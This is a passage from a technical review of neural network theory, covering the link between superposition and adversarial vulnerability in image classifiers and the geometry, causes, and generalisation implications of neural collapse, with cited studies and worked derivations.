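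The features of those earlier layers are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation, but redundancy could also explain it. Nanda and colleagues found more redundancy in an adversarially trained ResNet50, and repeated information is easier to compress whether or not features overlap.

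Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different result with another measure. They calculate an effective number of features by applying the effective rank formula to each dictionary direction's share of the total activation. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. It lowered the number by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes, but raised it to as much as double in tasks with two. The number also fell in very narrow networks and rose in wide ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones.

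The two findings may be compatible, because ImageNet is much harder for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10 is, and Bereska and colleagues found reductions where the task was hard for the network's size. But both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's real features.

### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the weakness to the data instead. In their account a feature $f$ is any function of the input, and it is useful if it correlates with the label $y=\pm1$, so that $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]>0$. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed perturbation:

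$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Some features predict the label well but are not robust, because an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the input. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps prediction, so networks learn these too. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

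Ilyas et al. (2019) built a training set of images that looked mislabelled. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it with that class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified ordinary test images well, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only what an adversarially trained network represents. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a much more robust network.

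Superposition could account for both results. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Images reduced to what a robust network represents may also contain fewer features, so each layer has fewer to pack in. It is harder to explain fragility on Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task by the data alone, since a network with enough dimensions solves the task robustly and only the narrow networks are fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say their findings leave room for other causes.

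Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also question how real the fragile features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 in the same way and trained networks on it with labels and with three self-supervised methods. With every method, robust features gave at least 79% of the accuracy that natural images gave, but non-robust features gave only 31% with the worst method. They conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one way of training. Networks trained on the supposedly robust images also did poorly against stronger attacks, so cleaning the data is probably not enough to make a network robust.

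### Would removing the overlap remove the weakness?

Overlapping features made the network fragile in the artificial task, but not every fragile network has them. Li, Pan and colleagues analysed a fragile averaging network that had ample room for separate features but merged them into two perpendicular directions.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that it may be the primary cause, but they acknowledge that they cannot change superposition directly in a real network and measure the effect on robustness. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They conclude that the controlled examples do link shared directions to vulnerability, but that how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks generally remains unresolved.

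Superposition and feature averaging lead to different predictions:

- **Transfer.** Attacks on averaging should work on every network that averages the same clusters, and attacks on interference only on networks that arrange their features similarly.
- **Adversarial training.** It should reduce the number of features if superposition is the problem, and increase it if averaged units have to split. Bereska and colleagues saw both. The increases came in easy tasks with spare capacity, where averaging is a plausible explanation, although they did not test it.
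- **Width.** Extra dimensions should help against interference if the number of features stays the same, but not against averaging.

The vision transformer experiment tested the last prediction on a single layer. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points, so interference between class directions in the last layer cannot be the main weakness of those networks.

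## Neural collapse: its geometry and why training produces it

Ten class directions have to overlap in a two-dimensional bottleneck, but the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier has hundreds of units, more than enough for ten. In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that trained classifiers arrange their class directions in nearly the same way, regardless of the images or architecture. They named this arrangement neural collapse.

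Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. For each architecture, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, which made 480 networks in total. They kept the network with the lowest test error for each of the 21 pairings of dataset and architecture. Every class had the same number of training images. Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, far beyond the point at which the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They call the part of training after that point the terminal phase.

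### Four properties and their measures

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last hidden layer's representation of training image $i$ of class $c$. Let $\mu_c$ be the average over class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average over all images, and $C$ the number of classes. The variation splits into a part within classes and a part between them:

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

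The last layer of the network gives class $c$ the score $w_c\cdot h+b_c$. Neural collapse consists of four trends as training goes on:

- NC1: the variation within classes vanishes, $\Sigma_W\to0$.
- NC2: the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
- NC3: the weight vectors $w_c$ line up with the centred class means. If $W$ has the weight vectors as rows and $M$ has the centred means as columns, then $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert_F-M/\lVert M\rVert_F\to0$.
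- NC4: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is nearest to $h$.

To track NC1, Papyan and colleagues used

$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B^\dagger$, the pseudoinverse, inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and is zero along all others. The measure therefore divides the within-class variance along each of those directions by the between-class variance, adds up the ratios and divides by $C$. Unlike $\Sigma_W$ itself, it does not fall merely because all the activations get smaller.

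The 2020 measure ignores variation within classes in directions where the class means do not differ. Several later papers use $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, which includes it. Suppose a layer has 512 units, the means of ten classes vary in nine directions with variance 1 in each, and the variance within classes is 0.01 in all 512 directions. The 2020 measure is then 0.009 and the simpler ratio is 0.57, so a threshold set for one measure is of little use for the other.

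All the measures of collapse fell during training and kept falling well into the terminal phase. For NC4, the researchers measured the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-mean rule disagreed, and this share tended to zero. They also reported that test accuracy and robustness improved during the terminal phase.

### The shape of the collapsed means

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. One way to build it is to take the columns of

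$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\Big(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ a column of ones. With three classes the columns are $(2,-1,-1)$, $(-1,2,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,2)$, each divided by $\sqrt6$. They have length 1, and the dot product of any two is $-3/6=-\tfrac12$, so the three classes sit at 120 degrees in a plane. Four classes form a tetrahedron with angles of 109.5 degrees. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle 96.4 degrees, and for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the angle is barely above 90.

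No arrangement with equal angles can spread the classes further. For vectors $u_1,\dots,u_C$ of length 1,

$$0\le\Big\lVert\sum_c u_c\Big\rVert^2=C+\sum_{j\neq k}u_j\cdot u_k$$

There are $C(C-1)$ ordered pairs, so their average cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$. It reaches this value exactly when the vectors sum to zero.

The same algebra can mislead anyone who measures NC2. Subtracting the overall average from the class means makes them sum to zero. If the centred means also have equal length, the average cosine between them is exactly $-1/(C-1)$, whatever the network has learned. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) states this as the centring identity and points out that it invalidates a family of claims to have found a simplex, including some in an earlier version of the same paper.

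For example, four centred means that point right, up, left and down in a plane have an average cosine of $-1/3$, as in a tetrahedron, because two of the six pairs have cosine $-1$ and four have cosine 0. The standard deviation of the six cosines is 0.47, whereas in a tetrahedron it is zero. Only the spread of the cosines is therefore evidence of a simplex, and it needs a baseline because random vectors can also have a small spread. Ten random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and once centred they have cosines close to $-1/9$ with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

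Papyan and colleagues measured the spread of the cosines by plotting their standard deviation over all pairs of classes. They also plotted the average of $|\cos+1/(C-1)|$, which is zero only if every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. Both fell towards zero for the class means and for the weight vectors, so the centring identity does not undermine their finding.

### What collapse does to redundancy

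A ResNet for CIFAR-10 typically has 512 units in its last hidden layer, and under full collapse their activations vary in only nine directions. Each unit then takes at most ten different values over the whole training set, one per class. Nine suitably chosen units determine the other 503 by a linear formula.

Each of the 512 units can have its own pattern over the ten classes, so the units need not be copies of one another, but they cannot all be uncorrelated. If no unit is constant, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix sum to 512, and at most nine of them are above zero. The squared eigenvalues therefore sum to at least $512^2/9$, so the root-mean-square correlation between different units is at least 0.33. Neural collapse thus forces considerable redundancy in any layer much wider than the number of classes.

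In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) tracked correlations between units alongside collapse. They trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ten times each. For each class, they calculated the absolute correlation between every pair of units over that class's training images. Treating these correlations as link strengths, they picked out the strongest set of 4,095 links that joins all the units without forming a loop, and sorted the links by strength. They could then compare two classes, or two halves of one class, by the mean squared difference between the sorted lists.

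The networks collapsed by the usual measures, with NC1 in the last hidden layer falling from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. But the correlation patterns became less stable. On CIFAR-10, the patterns of two random halves of the same class differed 61 times as much as before training, and on Fashion-MNIST they differed 242 times as much. The patterns of different classes also moved apart late in training by very unequal amounts, whereas in a simplex every pair of classes is equally far apart.

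These results are consistent with NC1 because correlation ignores scale, so it can be just as high when a class's representations hardly vary as when they vary a lot. As a class shrinks to a point, the correlations within it are computed from smaller and smaller remaining variation, which may well be erratic. Collapse therefore reduces the variation within a class without making what remains more orderly, and the high correlations calculated above come from differences between classes.

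Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that, at the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the data, were dead for a typical class, meaning they output zero for all of its training images. Most of these units were active for other classes, so a zero output still carries information about the label. The researchers had set the undefined correlations of dead units to zero, which inflated the measured distances between classes. Both trends were weaker but still present when they kept only units that were dead for fewer than a fifth of the classes, though on CIFAR-100 this left just 161 units. All the networks used ReLU and squared error, and the results show only that the changes accompany collapse.

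### Representations as free variables

The usual explanation of neural collapse relies on the unconstrained features model, which Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*. The model leaves out the earlier layers and treats the last hidden layer's representations of the training images as variables that training can set directly. A large network can fit almost any pattern on its training set, so the earlier layers can plausibly map each training image to any representation. But the model assigns no representation to any other image, so it cannot be used to predict test accuracy.

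Training in this model means choosing representations and last-layer weights together. Leaving out the constants $b_c$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{Cn}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Wh_{i,c},\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i,c}\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $n$ the number of images per class. The last two terms penalise long weight vectors and long representations.

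NC1 follows from replacing all the representations of a class by their mean $\bar h_c$. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and for fixed $W$ the scores are linear in $h$. The loss at the average representation is therefore never higher than the average loss. The penalty becomes smaller, because

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h_{i,c}\rVert^2=\lVert\bar h_c\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h_{i,c}-\bar h_c\rVert^2$$

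and the replacement removes the last term. Take a two-class problem in which two images of one class have representations $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the correct class leads by the value of the first coordinate. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181, and their average squared length is 6. Moving both to the mean $(2,0)$ lowers the loss to 0.127 and the squared length to 4. Any solution with variation left inside a class can therefore be improved, and the best solutions have none.

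### Why the means form a simplex

Each class now has a single representation $h_c$. The cross-entropy for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c}e^{(w_j-w_c)\cdot h_c}\Big)$$

For a given total of the exponents, a sum of exponentials is smallest when all the exponents are equal. Writing $\bar w$ for the average weight vector and $m_c=(w_c-\bar w)\cdot h_c$, this gives

$$\ell_c\ge\log\Big(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\frac{C}{C-1}m_c}\Big)$$

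The right-hand side is convex in $m_c$, so for a given average of the $m_c$ the total is smallest when they are all the same. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their average is at most $\sqrt{E_WE_H}$, where $E_W$ and $E_H$ are the average squared lengths of the weight vectors and of the representations. The average loss is therefore at least

$$\log\Big(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\frac{C}{C-1}\sqrt{E_WE_H}}\Big)$$

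Since the penalties depend only on $E_W$ and $E_H$, the best solution is one that meets this bound, and meeting it fixes the geometry. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only if the weight vectors sum to zero and every $h_c$ is the same positive multiple of $w_c$, which is NC3. Equal $m_c$ then make all the weight vectors equally long. Equal exponents make $w_j\cdot w_c$ the same for every wrong class $j$, and because the vectors sum to zero,

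$$\lVert w_c\rVert^2+(C-1)\,w_j\cdot w_c=0$$

The cosine between two weight vectors is therefore $-1/(C-1)$, and the class means, which point the same way, form a simplex ETF.

The simplex can have a considerably lower loss than other arrangements. With ten classes and $\sqrt{E_WE_H}=5$, its loss is 0.034, compared with 0.059 for perpendicular class vectors of the same lengths. The loss is lower because each wrong class scores $-5/9$ in the simplex instead of 0.

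Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, proved that every optimal solution is a simplex ETF when $E_W$ and $E_H$ have fixed upper limits. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, proved the same for penalties like those above. Fang and colleagues also showed that collapse does not emerge if the limit on the representations uses an $\ell_q$ norm with $q$ other than 2.

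Papyan and colleagues also derived the simplex from a model of noisy classification. They assumed that the classifier receives a class mean of length at most 1 plus random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the chance of an error falls roughly as $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$. The largest possible $\beta$ is $C/(4(C-1))$, which only a simplex ETF achieves.

They also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is the best linear classifier for its inputs. For squared error, the best weights are known in closed form. With no variation inside classes they reduce to $W=M^\dagger$, and for a simplex, whose non-zero singular values are all equal, $M^\dagger$ is proportional to $M^\top$. That is NC3. The network then picks the class with the largest $(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)$. To see that this is the nearest-mean rule, expand the squared distance:

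$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2=\lVert h-\mu_G\rVert^2-2(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(h-\mu_G)+\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert^2$$

The first term does not depend on $c$, and by NC2 neither does the last, so the largest product belongs to the smallest distance.

### Whether training finds the best solution

Zhu and colleagues showed that gradient descent can reach the best solution in the unconstrained features model when the layer has more dimensions than there are classes. Every point where the gradient vanishes is either a simplex ETF with the lowest possible objective or a point where the objective curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes points of the second kind.

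Neural collapse does not depend on a particular optimiser. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, SGD, Adam and the second-order method L-BFGS all produced it in a ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also appeared when they gave the training images random labels, so collapse does not show that a network has learned anything useful for new images. They also tried setting the width of the last hidden layer equal to the number of classes and fixing the final weights as a simplex ETF from the start, which saved over 20% of the memory for a ResNet-18 without lowering test accuracy.

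The model still differs from a real network, where the representations depend on the input through shared weights and weight decay acts on those weights rather than on the representations.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, closed this gap for residual networks and transformers, where each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Suppose the blocks together have to multiply a number by $e^2\approx7.39$. A single block that multiplies by $1+x$ needs a weight $x$ of 6.39, whose square is 40.8. A hundred blocks with weights of 0.02 multiply the number by 7.24, and their squared weights sum to only 0.04. In general, as $L$ grows, $L$ blocks with weights $a/L$ multiply the number by a factor that approaches $e^a$, while the sum of their squared weights, $a^2/L$, approaches zero.

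A very deep residual network can therefore move every training example almost anywhere while adding almost nothing to the weight decay penalty. Only the loss and the penalty on the last layer remain, which gives the unconstrained features model with representations whose length is fixed by a normalisation step. The global optima of the full network so approach neural collapse as depth increases. Their distance from it shrinks about as fast as $1/\sqrt L$, so four times as many blocks roughly halve it.

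The theorem assumes equally common classes and one weight matrix per block. With two matrices per block, as in most real networks, the total weight-decay penalty on the blocks no longer vanishes as depth grows, so the proof needs weight decay that weakens with depth. The theorem is also about the best possible weights, which training may not find. To test whether training produces collapse, Súkeník and colleagues trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks for 5,000 epochs on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. Deeper networks came closer to collapse.

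A training process does appear in the theorems of Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*. They studied a three-layer network with squared error, in the limit of an infinitely wide first layer. Wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, they proved, the representation of a training image with label vector $y$ is approximately

$$h\approx\frac1\gamma\,W(W^\top W)^{-1}y$$

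where $W$ holds the last layer's weights and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale factor. The image enters only through its label, so all images of a class share one representation. Gradient flow reaches such points, and for well-separated classes the test error vanishes as well. The formula holds for many different $W$, however, so it gives NC1 without the simplex.

### Depth can favour fewer directions

The analysis changes when several ordinary layers, without residual connections, follow the free representations. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) analyses the scores $Z=W_L\cdots W_1H$, where $H$ holds the representations and weight decay acts on every matrix. The smallest total penalty for producing a given $Z$ from $P$ matrices is proportional to $\sum_i s_i^{2/P}$, where the $s_i$ are the singular values of $Z$. With ten matrices, a singular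 value of 100 adds only 2.5 times as much penalty as a singular value of 1. The penalty therefore nearly counts the non-zero singular values, which favours low-rank scores.

A simplex for ten classes needs nine dimensions. Garrod and Keating's alternative needs only five, because it places the classes in five opposite pairs, each on its own perpendicular axis. The average cosine between classes is $-1/9$ in both, so distinguishing them by their cosines requires looking at the spread.

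Low rank has an advantage even without weight decay, as Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, showed. If every matrix has total size 1 (a Frobenius norm of 1) and spreads it equally over $r$ directions, each direction carries $1/\sqrt r$. Multiplying $L+1$ such matrices leaves $r^{-(L+1)/2}$ in each direction, so a larger $r$ loses more at every multiplication. The table gives the resulting gap between the correct score and the highest wrong score for ten classes:

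| Weight matrices $L$ | Simplex, nine directions | Opposite pairs, five directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

In the ordinary unconstrained features model, which has one matrix, the simplex has the lower loss. With two or more matrices, the pairs have the larger gap and hence the lower loss. Garrod and colleagues considered symmetric solutions in which all examples of a class share one representation. They proved that the best of these in the limit of infinite depth has only two dimensions, with the classes evenly spaced around a circle. They suspect that such solutions generalise worse, because their low loss comes from high confidence rather than well-separated classes.

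Yet collapse is common in practice, and these papers offer several reasons. The simplex is still a local optimum, so gradient descent tends to stay once it gets near. Garrod and Keating found that in wide layers, the set of weights that produces the simplex has more dimensions than the set that produces the five pairs, up to 9/5 times as many. In their simulations of ten classes, collapse became more likely as the layers widened and as weight decay weakened. Garrod and colleagues proved that in very wide networks, random initial weights steer early training towards collapse.

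The scores of real networks can form a simplex, or they can have low rank and not form one. Garrod and Keating found the second outcome when they trained a ResNet-20 with three final layers on CIFAR-10, using a strong weight decay of 0.01 on all the weights. Residual connections remove the disadvantage of depth, because a block with zero weights passes its input on unchanged. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a deep residual network can therefore copy the best shallow solution and keep the weights of its remaining blocks at zero.

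### When collapse sets in

The theorems about optimal solutions do not give how long training takes to approach them. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) varied depth, width, activation function and weight decay in fully connected networks and ResNet-20s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training used cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then squared error, because with cross-entropy alone the NC1 ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, even though training accuracy was 100% from epoch 10. The cross-entropy test used the simpler ratio of the two traces, so its result is not directly comparable with the 2020 measurements.

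Collapse set in when the average length of the representations had fallen to a particular value, which varied by less than 8% for a given network type and data set. Depth, width and weight decay changed how soon the network reached this value but hardly changed the value, while the activation function did change it. When Rupa multiplied the representations by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to the same value. The length is therefore a stable feature of the collapsed state, but not a useful warning sign, because it changes together with NC1.

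Both too little and too much weight decay prevented collapse. With Adam, a weight decay of 0.0005 was already too strong, although Papyan and colleagues used that value with SGD on six of their seven data sets and saw collapse. Networks with ReLU reached an NC1 ratio below 0.01, while those with smoother activation functions, such as tanh, stalled between 0.03 and 0.08.

### Rare classes merge

All the results above assume that every class has the same number of training examples. Fang and colleagues used the unconstrained features model to predict what happens when common classes have $n_A$ examples each and rare ones have $n_B$, giving an imbalance ratio $R=n_A/n_B$. The model still predicts that each class's features shrink to a point, but it no longer predicts the simplex. As $R$ grows, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors get smaller. In numerical solutions, those vectors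 became identical once $R$ passed a finite threshold. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse, and proved that the differences between the vectors vanish as $R$ tends to infinity.

The cause is the limit on total length. If seven classes have 5,000 images each and three have five, the rare classes supply 15 of 35,015 images, or 0.04% of the terms in the loss. The length used to keep their weight vectors apart would lower the loss more if it were used to separate the common classes. Stronger weight decay leaves less length available and lowers the threshold in the model.

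Fang and colleagues then tested for the effect in real networks by training VGG and ResNet classifiers on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping three, five or seven of the ten classes common and reducing the number of training images in the others. The weight vectors of the rare classes became parallel and equally long once the imbalance was large enough, and for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 the threshold was close to the model's prediction. A network in this state gives all the rare classes the same probability for every input, so it can only guess among them, even on its training images.

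Minority collapse can occur even when the rare classes keep all their examples. Fang and colleagues fixed the rare classes at five images each on CIFAR-10 and six on FashionMNIST, and added images only to the common classes. By the time each common class had 1,000 times as many images as each rare class, test accuracy on the rare classes had fallen.

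## Neural collapse and accuracy on unseen examples

Papyan and colleagues listed better generalisation among the benefits of neural collapse. As evidence, they compared each network's test accuracy when it first classified 99.9% of its training images correctly (99.6% on ImageNet) with its test accuracy at the last epoch, when collapse was much further along. The table gives the change in percentage points.

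| Data | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL-10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median gain of 0.35 points and a mean of 0.50. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and for ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet, the hardest data set.

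The comparison cannot show that collapse caused the gains, because no run trained for as long without collapsing. The learning rate also dropped tenfold twice during training, and a drop after the network had fitted its training images could have raised test accuracy by itself. The researchers kept only the networks with the lowest test error at the last epoch, which slightly biases the comparison towards gains.

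### Collapse on training images and on new ones

The measures of NC1 to NC3 use only training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also defined collapse for new images. In their definition of training collapse, endless training on a fixed set of images moves all the images of a class to one point. In weak test collapse, every new image also lands on one of $C$ points, though perhaps not the right one. In strong test collapse, every new image lands on the point of its most probable class. Each definition has to hold for training sets of every size.

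That requirement makes strong test collapse impossible in practice. It would have to occur after training on just ten images, and the best possible label for any new image could then be determined from the point the network mapped it to. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because added layers can replace the representation with a code for the network's own decision. But an ordinary network would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of exact points, which Hui and colleagues think unlikely.

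A network can show training collapse, or even weak test collapse, and still label new images at random. Good accuracy doesn't require collapse either. Networks trained for less than one epoch on a huge data set don't fit their training examples closely enough to collapse, yet they can match the accuracy of networks that collapse.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image data sets and tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. On training images the ratio usually fell close to zero, although VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 kept some within-class variation. On test images it never became negligible and stayed far above the training value.

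Hui and colleagues then varied the amount of data, training ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and VGG11 on subsets of FashionMNIST. With more data, the test images collapsed more and the training images collapsed less, so the networks that generalised best had the least training collapse. Part of this pattern arises because training stops at a finite time, and they expect the training variation to reach zero for every amount of data if training never ends. They also warn against treating lower test variation as the cause of better accuracy. A network that scatters the images of a class widely will misclassify some of them, so almost any improvement in accuracy should reduce the variation. They conclude that collapse is primarily an optimisation phenomenon.

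Networks in ordinary use may not collapse much even on their training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a ResNet-50 on two sets of photographs and in BERT, a language model, on two sets of texts. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps, and NC1 did not approach zero even after more than three times as many. The NC1 values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

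### Collapse with random labels

In 2020, Mixon, Parshall and Pi reported neural collapse in networks trained on random labels, before Zhu and colleagues did, according to *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022).

Collapse in the last layer cannot show whether a network generalises, so Galanti and colleagues examine the earlier layers. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest-mean rule labels almost all the training images correctly. In their experiments, effective depth grew steadily as they randomised more of the labels, although the last layer could separate the classes in every case.

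Galanti and colleagues turn this into a limit on test error, roughly as follows. Suppose that a network trained on half of the data mislabels a share $q$ of the other half. Within its effective depth, the network has then fitted the whole data set with a share $q$ of the second half labelled wrongly. If fitting a share $p$ of random wrong labels takes more layers than that, $q$ should be smaller than $p$. The argument assumes that mistakes fall on random images and random wrong classes. They consider this almost true of MNIST and CIFAR-10, although a classifier is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a ship.

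### Margins and other theoretical support

A network can get better at classifying unseen images after it has classified every training image correctly, because its margins can still grow. An image's margin is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, prove for the unconstrained features model that if gradient flow drives the cross-entropy loss to zero, the smallest margin in the training set grows without limit. They combine this with an upper bound on test error. One part of the bound counts training images that are misclassified or have too small a margin, and another is proportional to $R/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin between two classes and $R$ measures how flexible the network is. Once every training image is classified correctly, larger margins are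 the remaining way to lower the bound.

There is a gap between the two theorems because the bound assumes a fixed limit on the differences between scores, whereas in the first theorem these differences grow forever. Multiplying all the last-layer weights by ten makes every margin ten times as large without changing any prediction, so such growth can't improve accuracy. A margin has to grow relative to the size of the weights and representations, which collapse can achieve. In the earlier example with representations $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, moving both to their mean also raises the smaller margin from 1 to 2.

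The collapsed geometry does not determine test accuracy. The simplex can have any orientation, and the classes can occupy its corners in any order. Gao and colleagues found that networks converging to different orientations or class orders had very different test accuracy, although all had 100% training accuracy and almost the lowest possible loss.

Wu and Mondelli prove that collapse and low test error occur together in a three-layer network when a linear function separates each class from all the others by a fixed distance. They first train the network with the last layer frozen, then train all the weights. With $n$ training examples, the test error is at most of order $\log n/\sqrt n$, while NC1 falls below any chosen threshold. Linear separation is a strong assumption, since a linear classifier could already solve such a task. The proof also derives the low error from the trained network's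 limited complexity, not from its collapse.

### Timing in networks that generalise late

In ordinary training, fitting, collapse and generalisation overlap, so it is hard to tell which changes inside a network matter. They happen at different times in grokking, where a network memorises its training set, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts to generalise.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network saw half of the possible problems and trained for a million steps. To follow collapse, they used the clustering measure

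$$\text{NCC}=\sum_{c\neq c'}\frac{V_c+V_{c'}}{2\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}$$

where $V_c$ is the variation of class $c$ around its mean $\mu_c$. Low values mean tight, well-separated classes. The measure was already falling while the network was still memorising, and it fell sharply when generalisation began. Relative flatness, which describes how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, improved only when generalisation began. Han and colleagues conclude that collapse can accompany memorisation as well as generalisation.

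Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, found a closer link between neural collapse and test accuracy. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times the usual size to induce grokking. Within-class variation in the training set, rescaled by the length of the longest representation, fell as test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted its training images. This held for every strength of weight decay they tried, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier.

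Their theory explains the delay. Under technical assumptions and with squared error, the number of steps sufficient to fit the training set grows as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the number sufficient for collapse grows as $1/(\lambda\eta)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay. With $\lambda=0.01$, collapse may take around a hundred times as long as fitting the training set.

Sakamoto and Sato also prove a link between variation and accuracy. For class $c$, let $v_c$ be the variance of new images around the class mean, and let $m_{ck}$ be the distance by which that mean is on the correct side of the boundary with class $k$. The chance of misclassifying a new image of class $c$ is then at most

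$$\sum_{k\neq c}\frac{1}{1+m_{ck}^2/v_c}$$

With ten classes and $m_{ck}^2/v_c=100$ for every wrong class, the limit is 8.9%, and with a ratio of 1,000 it is 0.9%. But $v_c$ is the variance for new images, and Hui and colleagues found that it does not vanish. Another theorem bounds the difference between the training variance and $v_c$. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class, but it also contains a factor that compares the longest representation the weights could produce with the longest they do produce. That factor can be huge in a deep network, so low training variance does not guarantee a low $v_c$.

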